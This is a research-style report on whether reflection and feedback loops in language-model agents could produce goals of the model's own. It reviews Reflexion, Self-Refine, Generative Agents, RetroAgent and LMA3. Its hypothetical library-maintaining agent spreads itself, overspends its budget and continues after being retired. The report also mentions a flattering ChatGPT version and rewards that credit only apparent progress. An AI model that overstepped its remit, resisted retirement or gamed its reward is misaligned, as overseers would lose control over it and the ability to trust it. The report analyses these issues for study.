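# Reflection and feedback loops as a route to self-directed goals in language models: how the designs work and how to judge them

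## What would count as a goal of the model's own

A self-directed goal is one that an AI system sets or revises for itself instead of taking it from the people who build or run it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, ordinarily take their goals from people, such as a user who types a request. Some researchers propose that this could change if a model ran in a loop that recorded its behavior, had the model assess the record, and fed the assessment back into the system's memory, instructions, rewards or internal parameters. Under this proposal, the system would have goals that nobody gave it after enough rounds.

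Experiments can partly settle whether a model has goals of its own, but much depends on what people mean by a system "setting its own goals". The phrase covers at least four different things, and evidence for the easiest is not evidence for the hardest.

### From predicting text to acting

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training adjusts these weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network becomes good at predicting how a text continues. In an example from van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), a model given "A cat is" might assign a 90% chance to "an animal" coming next and a 10% chance to "cute". To write,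 the model picks a continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again. Further training, known as post-training, adjusts the weights to suit some use, often by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate well, so the model already has tendencies before a user gives it any text.

After that, the weights normally stay fixed, but the context, the text that the model receives as input, changes from one use to the next. A model can pick up a procedure from context alone. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine a model that knows nothing of multiplication and is instructed before every question to add A to itself B times. It can then multiply, although its weights haven't changed. A system prompt is a similar standing instruction. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines it as fixed text that precedes every call to the model and frames the task, so it is the natural place for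 a developer to state what the system is for.

To let a language model act on the world, developers put it inside an agent loop, a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then writes either a final message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After running the command, the program appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This can go on for hundreds of calls.

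Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the program sends the history again with each call, and anything that is to last must be stored in the model's weights or in text and code outside the model. When the history grows too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the program replaces it with something shorter. In an early version, this was a summary that the model wrote. The program sends the standing instructions separately. An agent on a long job could therefore have its exact instructions but only a paraphrase of the user's request, and the paraphrase could change the agent's purpose slightly without anything we would call a decision.

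*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, writes an agent at time t as Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic, such as routing or safety constraints. Both θ and Σ carry the subscript t because either may change over time. *SIA* describes a system that updates both the scaffold and the weights. It calls the scaffold "fixed", by which it means only that the scaffold is code and not model output.

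### Four things under one name

Suppose a developer sets up an agent with the system prompt "maintain this software library". It is a small library that other programs use to read dates. The agent can edit the code, run the tests and answer bug reports.

A user reports that the library misreads dates in leap years. The agent plans to reproduce the fault, find the function responsible, repair it, write a test and publish a new version. Nobody gave it these steps, but each is a subgoal, a goal adopted only because it serves a goal already given. Subgoals are usually called instrumental goals. An instrumental goal's value derives from what it achieves, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts it, whereas people regard a terminal goal as worth having in itself. Language model agents handle subgoals well. In a grid world described in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness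 in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent reliably fetched the key it needed to get through a locked door to its target. Developers rely on this ability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, calls for an agreed scope that defines, among other things, which subgoals the assistant may pursue.

The developer has added a line to the prompt for when the bug reports run out, telling the agent to find useful work and score it by how much of the code the tests cover. The agent picks the neglected time-zone module. This is a self-chosen task, meaning that the model proposes it, but a measure someone else defined determines what counts as a good choice. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose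 goals in an experiment borrowed from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly, and instances of the same model behaved much alike. The study covers one task and models from 2025, but it suggests that letting a model choose is not enough to get choices peculiar to that individual system.

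Some weeks later, test coverage is high but users are still complaining, so the agent rewrites the score to count complaints instead. This is objective revision, a change in what the system counts as success rather than in how it pursues success. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, does not include this. The learner can assess how well it is doing over a whole course of action, as *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, but the reward function that defines "well" still comes from outside. The library agent has changed its own measure of success, though this may be a smaller step than it seems. If it chose complaints because they are a better sign of a well-maintained library, then it used the developer's instruction to judge between the measures, and the new score serves the given goal just as the leap-year repair did.

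The agent might start spreading the library. It might send patches to other projects to replace rival date libraries with its own, spend its budget on this while bug reports pile up, and carry on after the developer announces that the library will be retired. Maintenance doesn't require any of this, and the pursuit would outlive the goal it might once have served. The agent would then have adopted a new end, which is certainly the sense of "a goal of its own" that makes the question interesting.

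*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "This is the sense in which the question of a machine's own goals is most interesting."*

Useless behaviour alone doesn't establish a new end. One variant of the grid-world experiment removed the door, which left the key useless, but the key still systematically influenced the agent. Habit is a more likely explanation than a new end, since keys usually matter in such puzzles. A new end would have to organise the agent's behaviour over time, so that the agent planned for it, gave up other things for it and returned to it after interruptions. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, calls the general requirement "behavioural unity of purpose".

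A system's "own" goals can also mean, more loosely, any goals its makers didn't intend. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asserts that AI agents "already promote goals of their own", and its evidence includes a version of ChatGPT that flattered users because training had rewarded positive responses. Nobody wanted that result, but the developer's reward produced it. Shea's *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026) argues that present AI agents act for externally imposed purposes even when they pursue goals at odds with their makers' intentions, and that there are only "tiny hints" of a path to anything more. The loose usage may do no harm in liability law, where the point is that someone must answer for the damage, but in this report it would make every badly designed reward a case of self-direction.

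### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis is that a loop that observes and rewrites the system it belongs to could lead that system to adopt new end goals, rather than only split the goals it is given into smaller ones.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give a good argument for taking seriously the idea that a model could have goals of its own. They argue that every autonomous system starts with goals given to it by a designer or by evolution. Agents also develop further goals while pursuing the given ones, influenced by their history, the actions available to them and their surroundings. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers to crack food open with a stone may start trying the stone on any object it finds. The monkey didn't choose its first goals either, so the fact that a programmer chose a machine's first goals doesn't mean that all its later goals belong to the programmer.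 Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested combining a lasting memory, periodic reflection on it, and tools that the system could extend. Reflection here means that the model assesses its own earlier output or conduct and uses the assessment in later steps. The library agent might keep notes on its repairs, conclude from them that silent changes of format hurt users most, and work differently the next month. That would produce different notes to reflect on, so two copies with the same prompt could eventually behave very differently.

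The rival hypothesis is that the loop produces scripted self-description, meaning fluent first-person statements about goals that come from a prompt, an inserted profile or training text, with no matching goal in control of action. This could easily happen with the memory design that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil borrow from a simulated town of artificial characters. Each character starts with a written backstory that defines its goals, and, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, the program later queries the model for generalisations about the character's values. One backstory describes a musician who loves to explore musical styles. If his reflections include "I like music", the loop has only restated the backstory in fewer words. The town's builders wrote that their characters' behaviour did not imply genuine agency.

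Readers' expectations also contribute to the problem. *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, argues that people carry over from biology the expectation that an intelligent system will pursue its own goals and resist constraints. Readers who expect this will give too much weight to a log full of phrases like "I have come to value" as evidence that the model has its own goals.

The two hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose the library agent writes that it now values stability for users above new features. If it has formed a goal, the change should show in which patches it accepts, and should depend on what happened to it during its months of work. If the sentence is a script, deleting it should change nothing, or a fresh copy with the same prompt and no history should write much the same sentence on its first day. Mixed cases are harder to judge. A loop may paste the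 agent's statement into the system prompt, where the model follows it as it would any instruction. The statement then controls what the model does, and the dispute is over where the statement came from.

### Four questions for any claim

*What can the loop rewrite?* The writable part of a system is whatever the loop can change, such as memory, plans, instructions, code, rewards or weights, and the rest is fixed. An agent that can edit its notes but not its system prompt or its score cannot directly replace its objective, however often it reflects. It also matters where the loop puts new text. OpenAI's rules for its models rank system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, and by default give no authority to the model's own earlier messages or to tool output. If the library agent saved a purpose in its notes, it would therefore read that purpose later as information,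 not as an order, unless the program placed it in a higher-ranking message or an instruction delegated authority to it. The same rules prohibit self-modification without authorisation and, under the heading "No other objectives", rule out any goal that the applicable instructions don't entail. OpenAI concedes that its production models don't fully follow these rules, but a developer who builds a goal-forming loop around such a model is still working against its training.

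A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of whether its declared goal controls its behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that inferring an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers relies on a strong and unsubstantiated assumption. The two settings differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, and behaviour would have to stay the same despite all four differences. The paper describes its case as preliminary and the question as open. Even so, a promise in a chat window to protect users from breaking changes is little evidence of which patch the library agent will accept late in a long release, when tests are failing.

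*Is the system's account of its goal accurate?* An agent can consistently pursue one goal while describing another. The library agent might report that its goal is stability for its users while choosing whatever gets the tests to pass soonest. Even if its report matches its behavior, that doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the same line in the prompt may have produced both.

A goal's provenance is its causal origin, which may be the operator, the prompt, the designer, training, or the system's own history. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that provenance is irrelevant to autonomy, which depends instead on whether anyone retains authority over the pursuit of the goal. An agent whose owner wrote all its goals and then gave up control is autonomous on this definition. The library agent is not autonomous as long as its developer can overrule it, even if it invented a goal from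 scratch. This may well be the better definition for deciding who is in charge, but knowing who can overrule an agent doesn't settle whether reflection generates goals, which is a question about causes.

Whether a model has its own goals is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately avoid making agency depend on being conscious or alive, and the four questions above concern what a system does, what it reports and what caused it. The library agent could pursue its own goal without experiencing anything, and a system that did have experiences might still do exactly what its prompt instructed.

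## How a reflective loop works, and which part it cannot rewrite

Many later reflective agents reuse parts of three designs published within weeks of each other in spring 2023: Reflexion, Self-Refine and Generative Agents. All three leave the model's weights unchanged and change only the text it reads. Which text a loop changes largely determines what it could do to its own goals.

### Three loops from 2023

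*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent several attempts at the same task, with a written lesson after each failure. It uses an actor to write actions, an evaluator to score them, and a self-reflection model to write advice. On each attempt, the actor produces a trajectory, which is a record of its actions and the environment's responses. The evaluator scores the trajectory, often just as pass or fail. After a failure, the self-reflection model uses the trajectory, the score and the lessons already in memory to write a new lesson. The program adds this lesson to memory, resets the task and starts the next attempt with the lessons in the actor's prompt.

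In one task in ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug, couldn't get a lamp to work and failed. It concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. This lesson changed the agent's plan but not its task, so on the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

The loop stops when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out, and returns the last attempt. Memory usually holds only the latest one to three lessons.

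The evaluator depends on the task. For questions with known answers, it compares the agent's answer with the answer key. In ALFWorld, one version was a hand-written rule that triggered reflection if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. For programming problems, the model writes up to six tests and runs them. These tests are its guesses at what the problem asks for, so a bad test is a mistake about the task and doesn't give the agent a different task.

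Self-Refine works on a single piece of text and needs no outside score. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model M with separate prompts for drafting, criticising and revising. Given a request x, and writing ‖ for joining texts together, the loop runs:

- Draft: y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)
- Critique: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)
- Revise: yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

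Suppose a user asks for code that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and the draft adds them one at a time. The critique is that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the answer directly, so the revision uses the formula. The loop runs until the critique contains a stop signal, for at most four rounds, and then returns the last draft. Nothing carries over to the next request. The researchers largely determine what counts as a better draft through their feedback prompt, which contains worked examples of good criticism for each kind of task. The code examples might be about speed, and the conversation examples about how engaging a reply is.

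*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil borrowed their memory design from it. Each character's loop takes in a written description and whatever the character perceives, and outputs the character's next action or line of dialogue. The loop has no task to finish and no stopping rule. The main evaluation ran for two days of game time.

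Everything a character perceives goes into a memory stream, a time-stamped list of short sentences. The list soon grows too long for the model's context window, so the program scores each record and puts only the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the record is new. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the current situation. The program scales all three terms to between 0 and 1, so they count equally.

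Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. That takes nineteen events rated 8, such as asking a crush on a date, or seventy-six rated 2, such as cleaning a room. In practice, reflection happened two or three times a day. The program shows the model the 100 latest records and asks it for three questions it could answer from them. The program then retrieves records for each question, asks the model for five insights with references to the supporting records, and adds the insights to the stream, where later reflections can build on them.

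A user asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. A version of Klaus without reflections picked Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he met most often but barely knew. Klaus picked Maria when he had reflections about who shared his passion for research.

The model also plans each day in five to eight chunks, then splits these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. When something unexpected happens, the model decides whether the character should react, and if so, the program regenerates the plan from that point. Plans are also stored in the memory stream.

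The town's best-known event is a Valentine's Day party. The researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention to host it, and the characters did the inviting and decorating without further instructions. Twelve characters heard about the party from Isabella or from one another, and five came. A user could also plant a goal by speaking as a character's "inner voice". For example, a user told the pharmacist John to run for election, and John decided to run and told his family.

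### The loop as a state and an update rule

The earlier notation for an agent, weights θ plus scaffold Σ, is too coarse here because it puts memory and the measure of success in the same box. A finer version of the state after round t is

Sₜ = (mₜ, pₜ, eₜ, θₜ)

with m for memory, p for instructions, e for the evaluator and θ for the weights. An update rule U produces the next state from the current one and from hₜ, the events of the round, including any response from outside:

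Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, hₜ)

Only memory changes in all three designs, so this reduces to Sₜ₊₁ = (mₜ₊₁, p, e, θ). U also stays fixed because it is ordinary program code in these systems. The blank column in the table is for any other system whose makers claim it sets its own goals.

| | Reflexion | Self-Refine | Generative Agents | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A task and a way to score it | One request | A character description and a stream of events | |
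| Memory (m) | Writable: the latest lessons | Writable: drafts and critiques, for one request | Writable: observations, reflections, plans | |
| Instructions (p) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed prompts and character sheet | |
| Evaluator (e) | Fixed: answer key, hand-written rule, or an instruction to judge or write tests | Fixed: the feedback prompt | Fixed: the importance prompt, with no measure of success | |
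| What the evaluator reads | The latest attempt | The request and latest draft | The event it is rating | |
| Weights (θ) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | |
| Update rule (U) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | |
| Stops when | An attempt passes, or attempts run out | The critique signals a stop, or four rounds have passed | No rule | |
| Output | The last attempt | The last draft | The next action | |

The instructions row is one of two that are easy to fill in wrongly. Park and colleagues turned each character's description into opening memories and expected behaviour to move away from those memories as more records accumulated. Their program also writes a fresh summary of the character's goals and disposition and puts it into prompts. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a short sheet with the character's name, age, traits and lifestyle goes into every prompt. An agent like this can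 rewrite the summary of its goals while a text it can't edit keeps each new summary closer to the original description.

An evaluator's verdicts can also change because of what it reads, even if nobody edits the evaluator. If it is a language model and its prompt includes the agent's memory, its verdicts can change as the memory changes. Suppose the library agent from the earlier example scores its own patches, with its notes in view, under the fixed instruction "prefer good patches". After a month of notes about angry users, it may interpret "good" differently than it did on the first day. None of the three designs, as their papers describe them, includes the agent's memory in the evaluator's prompt, but adding it would be a small change.

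### What reflection achieves

Shinn and colleagues reported that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. It also completed 130 of the 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points over seven tasks, and the preference score for GPT-4's conversational replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. In the town, 100 people ranked characters' answers by how believable they were. The full design scored 29.89, compared with 26.88 without reflection. Because that experiment measured believability, it can't show that the characters' stated interests governed what they did.

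Even in these papers, the gains depended on the evaluator. On 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Reflexion raised this to 68%, but with reflection and no tests it solved only 52%, because the agent kept editing code without knowing whether it was already right. On another set of Python exercises, Reflexion did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. In that set, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion did not help on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, either, and the researchers stopped after four trials without improvement. Self-Refine added 0.2 points to GPT-4's score in mathematics, a task where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

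Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can improve their answers when nobody tells them which ones are right. In some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's, the program checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched. Right answers were therefore never changed and wrong ones were retried, so even random guessing would raise the score. When the program used the correct answers this way, GPT-3.5's score on common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without them, it fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction, and GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two.

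They also found that part of Self-Refine's gain came from a weak first prompt. On a task of writing sentences that include a long list of given concepts, the model scored 81.8 with a clearer initial instruction and no reflection. Adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Those models are several generations old, and newer ones have done better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models with no outside feedback and found that, pooled across models, self-correction improved results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles called SAT, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong. On harder general reasoning and expert knowledge, that figure reached 13.25%.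 On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, a small net loss. Across the sub-tasks of the reasoning benchmark, average gains were larger where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although other language models supplied the ratings of checkability.

The same study included a word game in which a player gives one-word clues and there is no single right answer. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score went down. The other four models improved at the game, so reconsidering doesn't always hurt. Whether an agent has the right goal is much harder to check than any answer in these benchmarks. If a model revises its answer nearly every time it is asked to reconsider, its log could show many changes of goal even though it found nothing wrong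 with the earlier ones.

Part of the difficulty is that models treat their own text differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors, some as trivial as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. He measured the blind spot as

1 − P(correct | error in own answer) / P(correct | same error from user)

so that 0 means no difference and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own answer. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't start. The figures for planted errors probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

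Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, reflect without a surrounding loop, but most of this reflection confirms the answer they have already reached. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that usually less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, and that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models.

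Training can make reflection much more useful. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) first tried Reflexion's method on a small model, Qwen3-4B, without further training. Within three attempts, it succeeded on 3.5% of WebShop tasks, no better than the 4.5% for a simple agent loop. The researchers then trained the model with rewards that counted later attempts as well as the current one, which encouraged it to explore early and reflect on what happened. The trained model succeeded on 67.8% of tasks at the first attempt and 89.1% within three. The best model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning started higher, at 73.4%, but rose only to 75.2%.

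RetroAgent goes further by turning reflection into part of the reward. In the system of Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, the model ends each attempt by writing a lesson, a guess at whether it succeeded, and a number φ between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed. The lesson goes into memory. The number produces a bonus,

R_int = max(φ − Φ, 0)

where Φ is the best average success rate so far on that task. The program adds this bonus to the ordinary reward for success and uses the sum to update the weights. If the model has succeeded at best a quarter of the time, a failed attempt with φ = 0.6 still earns 0.35. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, RetroAgent beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 18.3% on ALFWorld, 15.4% on WebShop and 27.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

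RetroAgent would fill the table's blank column with writable memory, writable weights and an evaluator to which the model contributes a number. This is more than any of the 2023 designs allows. A developer could truthfully say that the agent helps to write its own reward, but the researchers fixed the formula and the definition of success. The bonus also ends once the model succeeds every time, because Φ, which can only rise, is then 1 and no value of φ produces a bonus. Until then, an attempt that only looks like progress can also get a bonus, because the formula doesn't check φ against the world. That could teach the model to do something nobody wanted, but the cause would be a badly designed reward, as with the flattering version of ChatGPT.

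Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, argue that loops like these are reliable only when they are connected to signals from outside the model, since otherwise the same model produces the errors and checks for them. The paper is theoretical, with no new experiments, and the results on SAT puzzles show that a model can sometimes check its own work. Still, the argument fits most of the evidence. It is a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead to self-chosen goals, because the outside signal that makes reflection work comes from an evaluator that the loop didn't choose.

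### The regress argument

A designer might respond by making the evaluator writable too. The loop would then practise meta-reflection, meaning reflection on the standards that guide its reflecting. The regress argument is that this can't free the loop from given objectives:

1. To replace an objective for a reason, the loop has to rank the new objective above the old one.
2. Ranking them requires a standard.
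3. That standard is itself an objective, and the loop isn't revising it at that step.
4. If the loop revises the standard later, it needs another standard to do so.

However many layers the designer adds, the top one comes from outside the loop. When the library agent switched its score from test coverage to user complaints, it relied on its instruction to maintain the library. To revise that instruction as well, it would have needed a further standard for judging instructions, perhaps one learned in training.

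Using the old objective to judge its replacement doesn't help. An agent whose only objective is test coverage would switch to one based on complaints only if it expected the switch to serve coverage, and the new objective would then be a subgoal of the old one.

The best reply is that a system with several aims can judge each one by its coherence with the others, so it doesn't need a higher standard for each. The library agent, for example, might have aims concerning coverage, complaints and stability. In March it drops the coverage aim because it conflicts with the other two, and adds a new aim of publishing fewer releases. In June it drops the complaints aim, judging it by stability and the new aim, and in September it drops the stability aim. The agent always has a standard that it isn't revising at that step, but by autumn none of its original aims is left.

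This exposes a gap in the argument. Some standard stays fixed at every step, but it need not be the same one each time, just as a shop can always have someone on duty without any one person working every shift. Reflection could therefore move a system far from its first objectives.

The way the system weighs conflicts and decides which aim to drop would still stay fixed. In a language model agent, the weights, the prompts and the update rule determine this procedure. A defender of the regress argument could call the procedure the real objective, but a rule like "drop whichever aim conflicts with most of the others" isn't about software or any other subject. It limits which aims the system can end up with but doesn't specify them. So a loop that revises its aims for coherence need not always serve the goal it started with. It is unclear whether current models could do this well, since they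 often approve their own work or change it needlessly when they have nothing to check it against.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire is a person's own when the person wants to be moved by it. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, and Frankfurt identifies the person with the second desire. By analogy, an agent's goals would be its own if it had higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which goals to act on, and those preferences determined what it did.

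This could be a good account of ownership, but it doesn't stop the regress. A preference about goals is another standard, and someone can ask where it came from. In Sophia, an agent design with a supervisory layer, the top standard is a creed that the system cannot edit. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the regress by identifying decisively with a desire, so that no further question arises. The nearest equivalent in a loop is the point where it stops revising. Self-Refine stops when it reaches the researchers' limit of four rounds or when the model's feedback is that the draft needs no more work. ChatGPT gave similar feedback on nearly all of its mathematics, including the wrong answers. So if an agent reads its goals and reports that it fully endorses them, that is not yet much evidence that it identifies with anything.

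An agent can try an objective, see what happens and adjust, but to judge whether the result was good it needs a standard that doesn't come from this feedback. Suppose the library agent stops adding features, and complaints halve while downloads fall by a third. The agent can't work out from those numbers alone which change matters more.

A stronger version of this reply needs no judge inside the loop. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of the library agent with slightly different objectives, keeps the ones that people use, and copies them with small changes. After enough rounds, the surviving copies might have objectives that nobody wrote down and that no copy chose for a reason. Evolution produced the capuchin monkey's goals in roughly this way. New goals can certainly arise like this, but selection produces them, and reflection is at most a source of variation.

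Since every agent starts from goals it was given, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue, the regress argument can't show that a system has no goals of its own. It does rule out a loop that reasons its way to goals from nothing. Anyone who claims that a system revised its objective should be able to say which standard the system used and where that standard came from.

The argument also covers only revisions made for a reason, but goals can change without one. During her two days in the town, Isabella received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. The suggestions had little to do with her character, but she rarely said no. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. No evaluator had ranked literature above her earlier interests. Park and colleagues attribute her agreeableness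 to the training that makes such models polite and cooperative, so her new interest probably came from her neighbours' suggestions and a habit of agreeing that was already in the weights.

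## Letting the model choose its own tasks

Isabella took up English literature by accident, because her neighbours kept suggesting it. Researchers in developmental robotics, who build machines that learn somewhat like children, have been trying since the early 2000s to design agents that find new goals. They call such an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "purpose", because it generates, selects and pursues its own tasks. Luc Steels brought the word into robotics from the psychology of activities that people find rewarding in themselves, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his collaborators developed measures of curiosity that a program can compute. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023), which Oudeyer also worked on, used ChatGPT for much of an autotelic agent's work.

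### Learning progress

An autotelic agent needs some way to decide which task to try next. Novelty is an obvious candidate, but an agent that seeks novelty could watch a screen of random static forever, because every frame is new. Many designs use learning progress instead, which is how much better the agent gets at a task by practising it. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it for a goal g as

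LP(g) = Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g)

where Pₜ(g) is the agent's chance of achieving g after t episodes of training, and k is the number of further episodes it spends on g. Nobody can observe the future success rate, so in practice most programs assume that recent progress will continue:

LP(g) ≈ Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g)

Suppose the library agent from the earlier examples is practising two tasks. Its success rate has risen from 0.20 to 0.50 on time-zone bugs, a learning progress of 0.30, and from 0.95 to 0.96 on leap-year bugs, a learning progress of 0.01. If it picks tasks in proportion to progress, it will work on time zones about 97% of the time (0.30/0.31). Tasks that it always fails and tasks that it has fully mastered both score zero, so the agent spends its time on tasks that are hard but learnable.

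Gaven and colleagues use the absolute value of the difference. If the success rate on leap-year bugs later fell from 0.96 to 0.70, the task would score 0.26 and the agent would go back to it. Their program also picks some goals at random, eventually a fifth of them, because otherwise the agent would never discover that it could make progress on something it hadn't tried.

The formula isn't specific to time zones or any other subject. If the library agent were improving faster at limericks than at fixing bugs, and limericks were among its options, it would practise limericks. A score like test coverage, by contrast, ties the agent to one kind of work. But the agent still needs a set of options, and in most earlier systems a person wrote it.

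### LMA3

Colas and colleagues wanted an agent that starts without a list of goals. Their system, LMA3, plays CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. In each episode, the agent has 25 steps to do things like open the fridge or slice an apple. The game sets no task and gives no score. Instead, a 2023 version of ChatGPT does three jobs, each with its own prompt.

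As the relabeller, ChatGPT reads the record of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to. In the first episode the agent acts at random. If it happens to slice a potato, the relabeller can name "slice a potato" as a goal, and the program stores the actions that led to it, so the agent can have a stored way to reach a goal before it has ever pursued it.

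ChatGPT also serves as the reward function. It reads the same record along with a list of goals and judges whether the agent achieved each one and at which step. The list includes the goals that the relabeller marked as achieved and the goal that the agent was pursuing. Since the prompt accepts any goal stated in words, nobody has to write a separate scoring rule for hiding an object or tidying the kitchen.

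For the first 4,000 episodes, the program picks goals at random from those the agent has already achieved. After that, ChatGPT also generates the goals. It reads the record of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 achieved goals, and combines two to four of them into a larger goal. One of its goals was to serve a meal of a fried yellow potato and a roasted red apple on a dining chair. The program replays the stored actions for each part in turn, sometimes cutting the last part short, and fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring ones it has rarely tried. These random actions may produce something new for the relabeller to name.

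The part of LMA3 that learns is a simple dictionary that pairs each goal with the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved it. This works only because the kitchen is identical at the start of every episode. Colas and colleagues chose this design to save money, since they were interested in where goals come from. Even so, the experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT and cost about $4,400.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected around 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "waste food". Different wordings are counted separately, so "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" would be two goals. The researchers also wrote 69 goals, such as frying the red potato, that they did not show the agent. They then searched its stored action sequences with a program that could reliably recognise these goals, and found sequences that achieved about 98% of them.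 In two of the five runs, the agent even completed the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook.

ChatGPT was a fairly good judge of success. On 100 episodes labeled by humans, it accepted 9% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. The false acceptances could do lasting damage because the program keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short sequence that ChatGPT wrongly accepted would replace a longer one that worked.

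LMA3's standard for a good goal came from its prompts and from ChatGPT's training. In one version of the relabeller's prompt, Colas and colleagues asked for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" in the episode. They also asked the goal generator for something interesting or creative, and left ChatGPT to interpret these words. The diversity of goals increased greatly when they replaced 11 plain examples in the relabeller's prompt, such as roasting a white onion, with 11 more elaborate ones, such as finding out whether the key holder has anything on it. Adding the goal generator increased diversity only slightly. Most of the goals it came up with itself were recipes, which the researchers attribute to the kitchen setting.

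The most interesting result for the question of self-direction may be that each run found goals that no other run did. We would expect this if an agent's goals depended on its history, but chance also played a part, since both the agent's exploration and ChatGPT's answers were partly random. The differences between runs are therefore not enough to show that the agents had different interests.

### Who proposes the task and who checks it

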